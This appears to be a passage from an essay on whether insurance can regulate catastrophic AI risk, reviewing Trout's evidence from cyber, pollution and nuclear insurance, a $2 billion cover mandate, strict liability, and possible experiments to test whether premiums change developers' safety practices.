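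Both sides can cite cyber insurance because one is judging whether insurers stay profitable and the other whether customers have a reason to become safer. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4% of premiums, so they charged enough overall, although strict exclusions contributed to that result. As Trout acknowledges, this doesn't show that careful customers paid less. An insurer can therefore stay profitable with a model that gives customers no reason to become safer.

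Pollution insurance is more relevant to catastrophes. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, or reduced harm only slightly. Insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Large losses justify more expensive inspections. The main American nuclear insurer can raise a plant's premium after an inspection, and its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports.

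Trout concludes that insurance works best as a regulator when it covers a few customers for very large losses, through a mutual or a specialist insurer with little competition, under clear liability rules. Today's AI market meets almost none of these conditions. Insurers told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, which is twice the highest limit that specialist AI insurers offer.

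Trout would therefore require the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries to provide it. Insurers probably wouldn't supply much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual or the state would have to make insurers pool the risk. Trout also wants developers to be liable for these catastrophes without proof of negligence, which would leave less to dispute in court. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can hurt the people it should protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth.

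The $2 billion requirement is more convincing as a way to pay for inspectors than as a financial incentive. In the earlier example, it adds only $2 million to the value of a $100 million precaution. Trout answers that beyond some level of damage, a higher limit would hardly change how careful anyone is. That may be true of a company that already does all it can, but it is doubtful for developers who are racing each other.

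Some advocates also have a stake in the outcome. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed safety auditors, sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends using such auditors. These interests are good reasons to want evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### Would anyone behave differently?

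The cheapest test would involve companies that use AI agents, because there are too few frontier developers for a proper experiment. An insurer could offer a 20% discount to a random half of 400 such customers for adopting two safeguards that reduce expected losses in its model, such as a delay on large payments and tested backups. After a year, it could use system logs rather than questionnaires to check how many customers in each half had working safeguards, and it should also compare their incident rates. If the discount improves companies' documentation of safeguards but not their incident rates, the result would support Schwarcz and Wolff's view of that market.

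A regulator could collect every insurer's quotes to see whether developers of similar size but different safety practices pay different premiums. If the premiums are similar, the model may keep insurers solvent, but it gives developers no reason to change their safety practices. If the premiums differ, the regulator could ask each developer to record its release plans before seeing its quote, then check what the developer changes afterwards.

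Leung and colleagues say that a serious failure at a model provider would count against their argument about shared models if it caused widespread losses without greatly disrupting the insurance market. They expect the first signs supporting the argument to be special limits or exclusions for provider failures, introduced within the next year or two.

None of this can test a payment for extinction, because nobody will ever make one. The model can still rank precautions, because an unknown rate needn't affect the comparison, as with the tax error. If two safeguards against the same disaster cost the same, one that removes 30% of the risk is better than one that removes 10%. A developer could publish such a ranking and its decision before its next release. If it skipped the better safeguard without giving a reason, the model would have had no visible effect on the developer's conduct.
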